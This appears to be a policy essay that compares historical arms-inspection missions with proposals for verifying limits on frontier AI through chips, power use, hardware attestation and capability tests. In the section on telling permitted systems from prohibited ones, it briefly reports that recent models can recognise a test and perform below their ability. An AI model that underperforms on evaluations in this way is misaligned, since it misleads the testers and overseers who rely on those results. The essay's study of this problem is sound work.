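The government could have ended the weapons inquiry at any time by withdrawing its invitation, but the loss of old records was probably a greater danger to the mission. If the plant's operators had followed the rules and thrown those records out, even a fully cooperative government could not have shown that its declaration was complete.

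### Libya

In October 2003 Britain and other countries intercepted large shipments of centrifuge parts on their way to Libya, which was planning to enrich uranium. Two months later Libya announced it would give up its nuclear programme. Muammar Gaddafi's government had just watched the United States invade Iraq and feared it might be next. It also wanted an end to sanctions and a return to the oil market, according to Kelley's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). Kelley was one of two weapons engineers the IAEA sent to Libya.

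Libya surrendered most of its programme to other governments, and the IAEA kept none of it:

- Drawings for a nuclear bomb, which had come from Pakistan, went to secure stores in the United States and Britain. They remained the IAEA's property, but it had no safe place to keep them.
- The centrifuge equipment went to the United States, along with the machine tools for making more.
- A cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, also went to the United States.
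- Fuel for a research reactor went back to Russia.

The two engineers had one day with the drawings, which they used to list the machines and explosives Libya would need to build the bomb. They then looked for these at about 20 factories, universities and test sites, spending a combined total of roughly 30 working days in the field. Libya said it had never tried to build a weapon, and the engineers concluded that this was largely true.

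The engineers' conclusion depended heavily on their hosts. No government had briefed them, and they chose the sites together with the Libyan agency that had run the programme. They noticed that everything Libya declared was within about 100 kilometres of Tripoli, but they had no other leads to follow. They could count centrifuges and cylinders, but not any copies of the drawings. Libya also refused to hand over financial records and government orders. A refusal does not always mean hidden weapons, and Kelley thinks officials were hiding corruption.

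Libya's cooperation stopped soon after sanctions ended and it could sell oil again. The IAEA also lost interest in some of what it had found. Libya's missile factories had special furnaces that could be adapted to melt uranium for a bomb. Inspectors put those factories on a list for regular visits, but the agency soon removed them because they did not handle nuclear material.

Libya had also declared chemical weapons in 2004, but Gaddafi had kept back some mustard gas munitions. The new government declared them after rebels overthrew him in 2011. The nuclear inspectors found no sign of a similar deception, though they had few means of discovering one.

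Many people see Gaddafi's death as proof that disarming is unwise. Kelley replies that Gaddafi had no working weapons programme to give up, only some documents and no system for using them. This is a fair account of what Gaddafi gave up, but a ruler deciding whether to admit inspectors may care more about what happened to him than about how advanced his programme was.

### Missile factories in Russia and Utah

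In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed as equals to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each wanted to be sure that the other had done so. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 of these and the United States 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

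Inspectors first checked each side's declared numbers, then watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that the bases had closed. Each side could also make short-notice visits to current and former missile sites, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. In the first three years, the United States sent 129 teams to watch the destruction of Soviet missiles.

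Destroying the old missiles would have achieved little if either side could secretly make new ones. The Soviet Union had assembled SS-20s, which the treaty banned, at a factory in the closed city of Votkinsk. The same factory still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railway wagons. The clearest differences were that the SS-25 had three stages instead of two and that its second stage was 20 centimetres longer.

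The American solution was to post inspectors permanently at the gate of a Soviet factory. In return, Soviet inspectors moved to Magna, Utah, outside a factory that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, each side could keep up to 30 people outside the other's factory day and night for 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant.

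At Votkinsk the monitors stopped any railway wagon large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. They weighed and measured it, and could pull it through an X-ray machine that showed the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year they could also choose a missile and look inside its canister. At Magna the Soviet monitors weighed and measured any vehicle above a certain size.

These limits protected most of the factories' secrets. The monitors never saw how workers built a missile, and smaller vehicles passed without a search. Both sides had approved the sensors beforehand. The Soviet negotiators had proposed the imaging equipment, perhaps because it let them keep making one of their most modern missiles without admitting Americans to the plant.

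Eight openings a year would probably have exposed cheating on a large scale. If the factory had shipped 80 missiles in a year and hidden banned ones in ten of the canisters, opening eight at random would have found at least one about two-thirds of the time, even if the X-ray machine had missed them all. The chance of finding a single hidden SS-20 would have been only one in ten, but hiding one missile would hardly have been worth the risk to the treaty.

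Both sides would have lost the right to watch the gates if, after the treaty's first two years, the Soviet Union had gone 12 months without assembling missiles like the SS-25. A side that expelled the other's inspectors could expect to have its own expelled. The inspections also needed the consent of other countries, because many of the missiles stood in allied states, as *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out. After the Soviet Union broke up, inspectable sites lay in six new countries, but the inspections continued until 2001, as planned.

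The treaty's inspections ended before the treaty did. From 2013 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, the 9M729, and said that Russia had deployed several battalions of these missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Monitors at Votkinsk would probably not have caught this missile, because that factory made ballistic missiles. But the right to short-notice visits had also expired, so the two governments argued over American intelligence that Russia would not accept.

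An arrangement like this also gets harder with more members. Two countries need two teams of inspectors, but 30 countries all inspecting one another would need 870. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who begin their proposal for AI inspections with Votkinsk, found that treaties between two parties use the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while treaties with many members use an institution's inspectors in nearly half of cases. The Votkinsk model would therefore suit a deal between the United States and China much better than a worldwide one.

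### Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack on a suburb of Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. The United States held off after Russia, Syria's ally, negotiated a deal for Bashar al-Assad's government to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical arsenal. Assad agreed mainly to avoid an attack that might have turned the civil war against him.

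The OPCW and the UN set up a joint mission on 16 October. Two weeks later the mission confirmed that Syria had destroyed the essential equipment at all its declared production plants (OPCW-UN Joint Mission, *Syria completes destruction of chemical weapons production facilities and mixing/filling plants*, 2013). By 7 November inspectors had verified 22 of Syria's 23 declared sites, according to a timeline in The Express Tribune.

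Removing the chemicals took longer. The first of the most dangerous material left in January 2014, and the Syrian government repeatedly fell behind schedule. By early June, 7.2 per cent of the declared chemicals remained at a single site, cut off by fighting. The last load left the port of Latakia on 23 June, bringing the total removed to about 1,300 tonnes. CBS News' *All of Syria's declared chemical weapons removed, official says* quotes the OPCW's head, Ahmet Üzümcü, as saying nobody had ever removed an entire arsenal of this kind from a country in civil war. An American ship, the Cape Ray, neutralised most of the chemicals at sea, and plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States dealt with the rest.

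Either the war or Assad could have stopped the mission. Its staff had to cross a battlefield, and rebels controlled some of the roads. Assad had a reason to let the work continue as long as he feared American bombs and needed the support of Russia, which had endorsed the deal.

Üzümcü said only that Syria had handed over everything it had declared. Barnes (2014), in *The Last of Assad's Known Chemical Weapons Are Now Out of Syria*, reported doubts that Syria had declared everything it had. Reports of new gas attacks had appeared while the mission was still shipping chemicals out. In May 2014 an OPCW team investigating one of the reported attacks came under attack, and in June it reported that chemicals such as chlorine had been used as weapons.

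The chlorine attacks did not prove that Syria had lied in its declaration, because the convention lets states keep chlorine for ordinary uses such as treating water, though it forbids using it as a weapon. Sarin has no comparable ordinary use, so the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 was stronger evidence. It killed more than 80 people, and a joint UN and OPCW inquiry blamed the Syrian government. The undeclared bombs and rockets reported in 2026, after Assad's fall, are stronger evidence still, because inspectors could examine the weapons themselves.

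Even so, the mission was worthwhile. Assad could no longer use those 1,300 tonnes, and neither could the armed groups that later overran much of the country. But the "100 per cent" figure covered only declared weapons, and people who heard it could easily have missed that limit.

### What an agreement gives inspectors

Inspections are much cheaper when the state has agreed to them. In South Africa, Kelley's weapons work took about 30 days in the field, while other inspectors spent hundreds of days on the uranium accounts. They drove rental cars and stayed in ordinary hotels. Inspections in Iraq had required helicopters, a spy plane and repeated threats of war. A cooperative state can also explain its own records, which saves inspectors years of guessing.

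A state's agreement to inspections does not show that its declaration is complete. South Africa could make a convincing case that its declaration was complete because its bomb fuel had come from one known plant, whose records put an upper limit on the amount. At Votkinsk, Americans watched the gate through which every large missile had to leave. The inspectors in Syria had no such limit, so they could confirm that 1,300 tonnes of chemicals had left the country but not how much had been there originally.

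An agreement also lasts only as long as the host wants something from it. Libya stopped cooperating once it had got what it wanted. The superpowers kept their monitors in place for 13 years because each still wanted to watch the other's factory. Hatt's proposal to lift sanctions on Iraq in stages would have made sense in Libya too, because Gaddafi's government would have had more reason to keep answering questions if some of its reward had depended on the answers.

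## Separating the causes of success from the circumstances

The missions in Iraq, South Africa, Libya and Syria and the inspections under the INF Treaty all helped get rid of weapons, and each had several things in its favour. A designer needs to know which of these a new body would need. Some are easy to rule out. Iraq had just lost a war when UNSCOM arrived, but South Africa had not, so the host country's defeat cannot be essential.

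A condition of success is a circumstance without which a mission would probably have failed, so a mission that succeeded without it is strong evidence that the circumstance is not a condition. Finding a circumstance in every successful mission is much weaker evidence that it was needed, because successful missions also share many things that made no difference. A change within a single mission is better evidence. If a circumstance disappears while the host and the weapons stay the same, and the mission then runs into trouble, there are fewer other explanations for the trouble.

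### Seven candidate conditions

Here a mission counts as a success if it got rid of most of the weapons or equipment it dealt with. Iraq has two columns because its circumstances changed so much.

| Condition | Iraq, 1991–96 | Iraq, 1997–98 | South Africa | Libya (nuclear) | INF Treaty | Syria, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among major powers | Yes | Lost | Not tested | Yes | Yes | Yes |
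| Leverage over the host | Yes | Weakened | Little | Yes, then lost | Yes, in both directions | Yes |
| Host consent | Under threat | Withdrawn | Yes | Yes, then lost | Yes | Under threat |
| Countable objects | Missiles, but not germs | No change | Yes | Centrifuges, but not drawings | Yes | Declared stock only |
| Protected secrets | Few | Few | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Outside intelligence | Yes | Yes, but Iraq called it spying | Little | Little | Yes | Unclear |
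| Defined end point | On paper | Doubtful | Yes | For the removals | Yes | Yes |

In every success, no major power obstructed the work and inspectors had at least some physical objects to count. UNSCOM disarmed Iraq with little willing consent and little protection of secrets, so neither was essential to disarmament. The engineers in Libya did their work without outside intelligence once they had arrived.

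Agreement among the major powers also broke down shortly before a failure, when the Security Council split over Iraq in late 1997. Leverage weakened before the trouble in both Iraq and Libya, but South Africa cooperated under little outside pressure because its government wanted a clear record. Every case would fit if "leverage" meant any reason a host has for cooperating, but the condition would then be too broad to be much use. It is more useful to a designer to require that the host's reason for cooperating last as long as the inspections do.

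The evidence on whether to set end points is mixed. Iraq had less reason to comply once American officials said that sanctions might never end. But the INF inspections had expired by the time the United States accused Russia of cheating. It seems sensible to promise the host an end to its punishment without promising an end to monitoring.

### Why five missions prove so little

Suppose that none of the seven conditions had any effect on success, but that each was present in 80 per cent of all missions. A given condition would appear in all five successes about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the conditions occurred independently, the chance that at least one of the seven would appear in all five is about 94 per cent. A designer who looked for a condition common to all five successes would therefore nearly always find one, even though none had any effect.

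Agreement among major powers may well be this common, because governments seldom send inspectors over a great power's objections. The table leaves out missions that a great power prevented, since they never took place. The five missions in the table are also there because people still write about them, usually because something about them went well.

Adding a less celebrated case shows how much depends on which cases are chosen. The Allies inspected Germany after the First World War. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) treats this as evidence that intrusive inspection could verify limits on armies and aircraft, because both the British and the French thought it had worked. But Germany deceived the inspectors, so the mission could be entered in the table as either a success or a failure.

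In Iraq, several conditions also deteriorated together. Between late 1996 and late 1997, the Council split, the offer to lift sanctions lost its credibility, and UNSCOM began investigating the organisations that guarded Saddam Hussein. Comparing Iraq before and after these changes can't show which mattered most. They may not be separate causes, because a divided Council could neither threaten Iraq convincingly nor promise it anything.

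The answer also depends on what counts as success. If a mission has to convince sceptical governments that the weapons are gone, Iraq and Syria count as failures, while South Africa and the INF Treaty remain the clearest successes. In both successes, the hosts consented and kept some secrets off limits, and a single plant or factory limited what they could hide. Iraq met none of these conditions. A body meant only to remove known weapons may therefore need mainly leverage and the backing of the great powers, while one meant to reassure rivals probably needs consent, protected secrets and a limit on what the host can hide. Most proposals for AI oversight are closer to the second kind.

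### Secrets as an obstacle to agreement

A theory can help where cases are few, because it explains how a condition would work and predicts what else should be true if it does. Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree to arm less, when doing so could save them much of what they spend on their armed forces. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on theirs in 2016. Fear of cheating is not a full explanation, since a government could let in enough inspectors to prove that it was complying.

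Coe and Vaynman answer that access reveals too much else, which is the transparency-security trade-off that Harack and colleagues later built into their assumptions. In their model, one state could arm secretly and the other watches. If we ignore the lower value of future benefits, the first state will keep an agreement when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S + k ≥ λ × G

where:

- λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period
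- τ is the chance of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded
- S is what the two sides gain in total from the agreement, which can go towards rewarding compliance
- k is the cost of arming
- G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished

In an invented example, S is 2, k is 0.2 and λ is 10 per cent. If the new weapons are worth 8 to the cheat, the other side must detect about 22 per cent of efforts in each period. If they are worth 18, it must detect about 78 per cent. If access good enough to detect more than half of all efforts would also let the inspecting state learn how to win a war, an agreement is still possible when the weapons are worth 8, with detection anywhere between 22 and 50 per cent. No agreement is possible when they are worth 18, because any inspection strict enough to prevent cheating would be too dangerous for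 the state under inspection.

Without that ceiling, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. But the model assumes that both sides would gain from restraint, and Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses that verification cannot create this shared interest where it doesn't exist. Shared interest is therefore a candidate condition too, although it can hardly be tested with a table that includes only missions that took place.

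Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods that account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships by treaty without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in plain view, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor compliance. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused them. Its naval leaders feared that inspectors would discover how small British stocks of war material were, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

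The superpowers faced the same problem in the Cold War. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that would have needed inspectors.

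In the first INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not safely accept them itself. It later found a safer method, the gate monitoring used at Votkinsk.

For Iraq, Coe and Vaynman draw on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who used captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings in which officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places connected with Saddam's security, such as his palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him.

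The recordings are good evidence because the speakers did not expect outsiders to hear them. But Coe and Vaynman go too far in claiming that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and there would have been no war. Iraq hid its biological programme until 1995, so for the first four years it had an ordinary reason to obstruct inspectors. The theory explains the refusals of 1996 to 1998 much better.

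The INF case has a different weakness, because either the safer inspections or the new Soviet leadership might explain the treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the year the second round of talks began. He and his colleagues decided that the Soviet military objected to inspectors more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. In a later book, Vaynman herself argues that domestic upheavals such as changes of leader can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

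An independent inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying could avoid the trade-off only if both sides believed that it was impartial and that no intelligence service had infiltrated it. Iraq had good reason to doubt this about UNSCOM.

### Why some weapons are easier to control

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Political scientists have compared 24 technologies used for arms, some in more than one period, by two properties. Distinguishability affects how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more inspectors will learn about things outside the agreement.

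| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft, artillery: some agreements, checked by spying or limited visits |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons: some agreements, often with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology, space weapons since 1970: almost no agreements |

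The same nuclear enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors need to go inside. But the plant usually stands apart from the rest of the armed forces, so a visitor learns little there about tanks or submarines. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but did not raise any wider military danger.

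Space weapons give the most convincing evidence, because the superpowers negotiated about them while reaching agreements on other weapons. In June 1979 they signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles, yet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons stalled that same year. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, which could in theory capture a satellite as easily as repair one, and the United States struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle wouldn't capture satellites. Another attempt failed between 1987 and 1989, while the two governments were admitting each other's inspectors to their missile bases. Relations between Washington and Moscow can't explain why one negotiation succeeded while another failed at the same time, but differences in the technology could.

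Missiles are a less clear case. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, but by 1972 they had agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The comparison of technologies suggests instead that agreement came because military missiles had become easier to tell apart from civilian rockets. The missiles had moved into underground silos, while the rockets still took off from large open launch sites. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space launch sites by 1962, which favours the second explanation a little. But satellites improved while the silos were going in, so we can't separate the two causes using one pair of negotiations.

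The technology table also provides less evidence than its 29 entries suggest, because sixteen are in the top right-hand box and only two are in the top left. Biological weapons are the only weapons in the bottom right-hand box covered by a treaty, and that treaty provides for no inspections. This supports the theory, but that box's five entries are too few to show that agreement on such technologies is impossible.

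### What larger samples add

Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements describes 99 verification mechanisms, such as a right to visit a base or watch a missile being destroyed. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 31 agreements behind these mechanisms, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33. The difference does not affect their findings about who inspects whom, because both teams calculated their percentages from the same 61 bilateral and 38 multilateral mechanisms.

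Bilateral agreements nearly always leave inspection to the parties. In multilateral agreements, a body created by the treaty does the inspecting in 26 per cent of the mechanisms, and an existing outside organisation does it in another 21 per cent. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. But all ten clauses that forbid interference with a rival's satellites or other national technical means are in bilateral agreements. An AI body that combined its own inspectors with such a clause would have no precedent in these data.

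Institutions account for only 21 per cent of the mechanisms in the database but nine of the 13 that let someone challenge a suspected cheat. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters in hostile situations. That may be true, but the database records what treaties allow, which can include rights no one has ever used, such as challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The figures are therefore a good guide to what negotiators have been willing to write down, but they don't show that institutions are better at catching cheats.

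*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification, and the 2000s produced none. Wan and colleagues infer that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Yet they also write that the most durable arrangements arose between adversaries who had no other way of knowing whether the other side was cheating, which seems closer to distrust. Timing alone can't settle which explanation is right, or rule out the simpler one that by 2000 governments had already dealt with the weapons they most wanted to control.

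A separate analysis of the 128 agreements compares the power to inspect, the burden of complying, and the power to contest a finding. The first two tend to rise together, while the power to contest rises less. Bilateral agreements have more inspection and heavier duties. Agreements with many members give those members more chances to consult but weaker powers to inspect. This pattern should worry anyone designing a body with worldwide membership, though it does not show that states would comply more if they had more power to contest findings. A count of clauses also does not show which states they affect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks mild by this measure, but it requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, and India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory.

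None of these counts measures whether agreements worked. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties on many subjects to find out, 82 of which gave enough detail to combine statistically. Treaties on trade and finance generally had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable benefit overall.

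Outside trade and finance, enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion was the only design feature associated with better results, according to a summary for policymakers by two members of the team (Poirier and Hoffman, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*). Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

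The evidence that treaties need enforcement to work is much thinner than it sounds. If they did need it, that would be very bad news for a body that only inspected. Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the review covered 53 treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that 20 of these were on trade and finance, and that nine of those had enforcement. Two of the five environmental treaties had it, and none of the 28 on rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did. Outside trade and finance, the case for enforcement therefore rests on two environmental treaties. The review included no security treaty with enforcement, so a designer can't use it to judge whether penalties would help an arms control body. Within trade and finance, where many more treaties had enforcement, it made no difference.

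The finding on oversight is also easy to misread, because governments may insist on oversight when they expect cheating. Treaties with inspectors could then have worse results than treaties without them, even if the inspectors do some good. In the same way, patients who take the strongest drugs may die more often even if the drugs help, because doctors give those drugs to the sickest people.

Governments also choose which treaties to join, which makes a treaty's effect hard to measure. A country that never wanted a nuclear weapon loses little by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the treaty is not the cause of its good behaviour afterwards. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 statistical studies linked membership with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant link. In the best attempt to correct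 for this problem of self-selection, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members with non-members that seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members.

The gap Fuhrmann and Lupu found between members and non-members is large enough that selection would have to be very strong to explain all of it. But they could only match countries on what outsiders can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that. CSIS therefore suggests studying individual cases in depth to find out what governments wanted. South Africa, for example, had decided to dismantle its bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991. In a comparison of members with non-members that left out this history, its years as a member without nuclear weapons would look like a success for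 the treaty.

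## What inspectors could observe in frontier AI

The large data centre is frontier AI's nearest equivalent to South Africa's single enrichment plant. Inspectors can find it, count its chips and measure its electricity use. But people usually worry about the trained model, which is a file, and the ideas behind it may have come from a few people with a single server.

### Chips, buildings and electricity

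Training a frontier model occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. An operator can declare the chips by serial number, and inspectors can check the declaration on site. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of overseeing AI through its hardware and considers site visits and power metering possible now. A register that tracked each advanced chip from manufacture to disposal would need some engineering work but no new science.

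Such a register is realistic because fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced kinds of chip in 2023. Harack and colleagues point out that if inspectors know how many chips those factories have shipped, every chip they find in a declared building is one fewer that could be in a secret one. The count would have to be very accurate, though, since a gap of 1 per cent in ten million chips would leave 100,000 missing. Harack and colleagues also warn that the best graphics cards for gaming are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so the register might have to include them.

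Timing a chip's replies can also help to prove where it is. A trusted computer sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres from the computer. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network for these checks would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network would show roughly where a chip was but not what it was computing, and armed forces might object to revealing even the location.

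Power use is a good way to detect the biggest sites. Belfield thinks a 5-gigawatt training run is possible by 2030, and nobody could hide a run that size from satellites or the electricity grid. But BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, drew only about 150 kilowatts on average while it trained, roughly as much as 120 American homes. Power readings also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise a false alarm.

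The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, rejects the whole approach, arguing that the United States and China both made a category error in 2025 by treating AI as a weapon that could be counted and capped by treaty. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability and says the real competition is over inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. The institute is right that inspectors cannot count AI as they counted missiles, but they can count or measure every input on its list except talent, because the others are physical.

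### Why the count loses value

The number of chips shows how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Companies report the figure themselves, and Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical way to check it.

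A fixed threshold also goes out of date in two ways. The compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest run reached would, three years later, cover runs one sixty-fourth the size of the largest. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If that need halved every year, after three years a developer could use an eighth of the permitted compute to build a system that once needed all of it. Inspectors would then check many ordinary models and miss some dangerous ones. The body could revise the threshold every few months, but it would need to know how efficient the newest methods were, which companies keep secret.

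Openly released models further limit what inspectors can learn from counting large training runs. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that the knowledge available from the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Adapting a released model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it. A model can also perform better if its user gives it more computing time for each answer. Inspectors who watched only the largest training runs would see each new level of capability arrive, but they might have only months before others had something similar.

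Monitoring compute could still be useful. Daley treats compute as a warning sign, not a measure of capability. A large training run needs chips and power before it produces a model, so inspectors can learn of it in time to object.

### Research on a single server

Some people who want to halt the development of more powerful AI would restrict research as well as compute, because better algorithms would otherwise undo a limit on chips. Scher, who helped draft a treaty that would do this, asks how governments could check that researchers were complying.

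The main difficulty is that AI research can require very few chips. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had come up with about half of these methods using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A standard server holds eight. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

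Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and some of the most valuable methods improve results only at scale. A group working in secret would therefore want time on a large cluster, where inspectors could review the training code for undeclared methods. A group that had a large secret data centre would avoid this check, and Scher considers such data centres the hardest problem.

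Scher lists 28 measures, of which he expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. Defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, and asylum for the informant's family. For companies that have declared themselves, Scher prefers automated code reviews, which could report violations without showing the code to a human inspector. The oversight body could also post auditors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

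These measures work best while research depends on people. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance the frontier, so a serious secret project would have to recruit from a small group, any of whom might reveal it. If AI systems take over most of the research, a project could run with chips and very few people, leaving few potential informants. Scher expects a large shift in that direction within several years. He also warns that governments could misuse some of his measures to spy on critics or suppress legitimate research.

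An oversight body could probably keep well-known companies from doing prohibited research, but it could not assure a suspicious rival that no small team was continuing it in secret.

### Telling permitted systems from prohibited ones

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could use a neutron detector to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, because the two missiles carried their warheads differently. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) observes that AI offers no comparable physical measurement. The same cluster can train both permitted and prohibited models.

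Software can recognise AI training from its use of power, chips and networks. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, it did so with 95 per cent accuracy. But nobody had systematically tried to deceive it, and inspectors cannot tell what a model will be able to do just from knowing that a cluster is training it.

A treaty can partly avoid this problem by changing the rule, as the American consultants proposed for atomic energy in 1946. In Daley's example, the United States and China would have to declare every training run above a certain size in advance, and any large run that was undeclared or unmonitored would be a breach, whatever the model was for. The declared models could still be dangerous, so somebody would have to test them.

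Monitoring compute can give inspectors a warning before a model exists, while capability tests directly examine the dangerous abilities people fear. But testers need access to the model, and a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous ability is much less convincing than a successful one, which shows that the model has it. Testers may fail because they prompted the model badly, or because it recognised the test and performed below its ability, which Rost notes recent models can do.

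Even if a model does not deliberately underperform in tests, it is hard to show that it lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose that testers ask it 300 times to carry out a dangerous task and it fails every time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, a user who tried 10,000 times might succeed about 100 times.

Scher concludes that nobody can currently set a reliable upper limit on what a model can do, and that test results can only show where further investigation is needed. According to Fujimoto and Benz, methods for working out how a model reaches its answers are also not yet good enough to provide evidence that experts would generally accept. An oversight body could therefore reasonably refuse to approve a model because of a test result, but it should not certify a model as safe because it passed.

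### Proving a claim without revealing the model

Inspectors who could read everything in a data centre would also learn a company's best methods. Hardware attestation might avoid this. It is a signed record of what a chip has been used for, produced by the chip itself or by a device connected to it. Harack and colleagues describe how such records could let a developer prove a claim about a training run:

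1. During training, the hardware calculates a short digital fingerprint of the code, the data and the model, and sends it to the inspectors. They can't work out the files from the fingerprint, but any change to the files would change it.
2. Later, the developer copies the files to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that these are the files from the training run.
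3. The inspectors' programs examine the files inside the neutral data centre and release only the result, such as whether the run stayed within its limit.

A developer could also save copies of the model at intervals during training. The neutral computers could then rerun the training between two of these copies to check whether the result is the same. The same data centre could run capability tests without showing the developer the questions in advance or giving the testers the model.

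Some leading chips already have the security features needed for the fingerprints. Adding new features would take years, and a rival might not trust them, because nobody can examine the whole of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that separate devices in the network equipment fingerprint all the data passing through. These devices could use older, simpler chips that both sides could make together. Designing and installing them might take several months of focused work, though the group admits that the cost and time of doing so on a large scale are unknown.

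Overall, Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Ansari's ratings, published in April 2026, show which parts are missing:

| Readiness | Method |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Site visits, power metering, cloud companies' records |
| Needs engineering | Chip registers, location checks by timing |
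| Needs research | Meters on chips that count operations, attestation of training that could withstand a hostile state, proof by repeating parts of the training |
| Speculative | Large runs that start only when several governments approve them electronically |

Several of the methods a treaty would most need are thus the least ready. Ansari cites estimates that the on-chip devices would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. He fears that chip-making may have spread to more countries by then, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include them. This timetable applies to new features on chips, so it doesn't contradict the shorter estimate for network devices.

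One obstacle Ansari reports is that the security features on Nvidia's chips cannot yet cover many chips working together, which frontier training requires. This obstacle may already be shrinking, because the earlier paper he drew on said that Nvidia had suggested adding the ability in its next generation.

Ansari would hold the hardware to the standard the IAEA applies to seals, which a state may be able to break but not without leaving evidence. Even perfect attestation would cover only chips that carry the device or connect to it, so it could show that a declaration was correct but not that it was complete.

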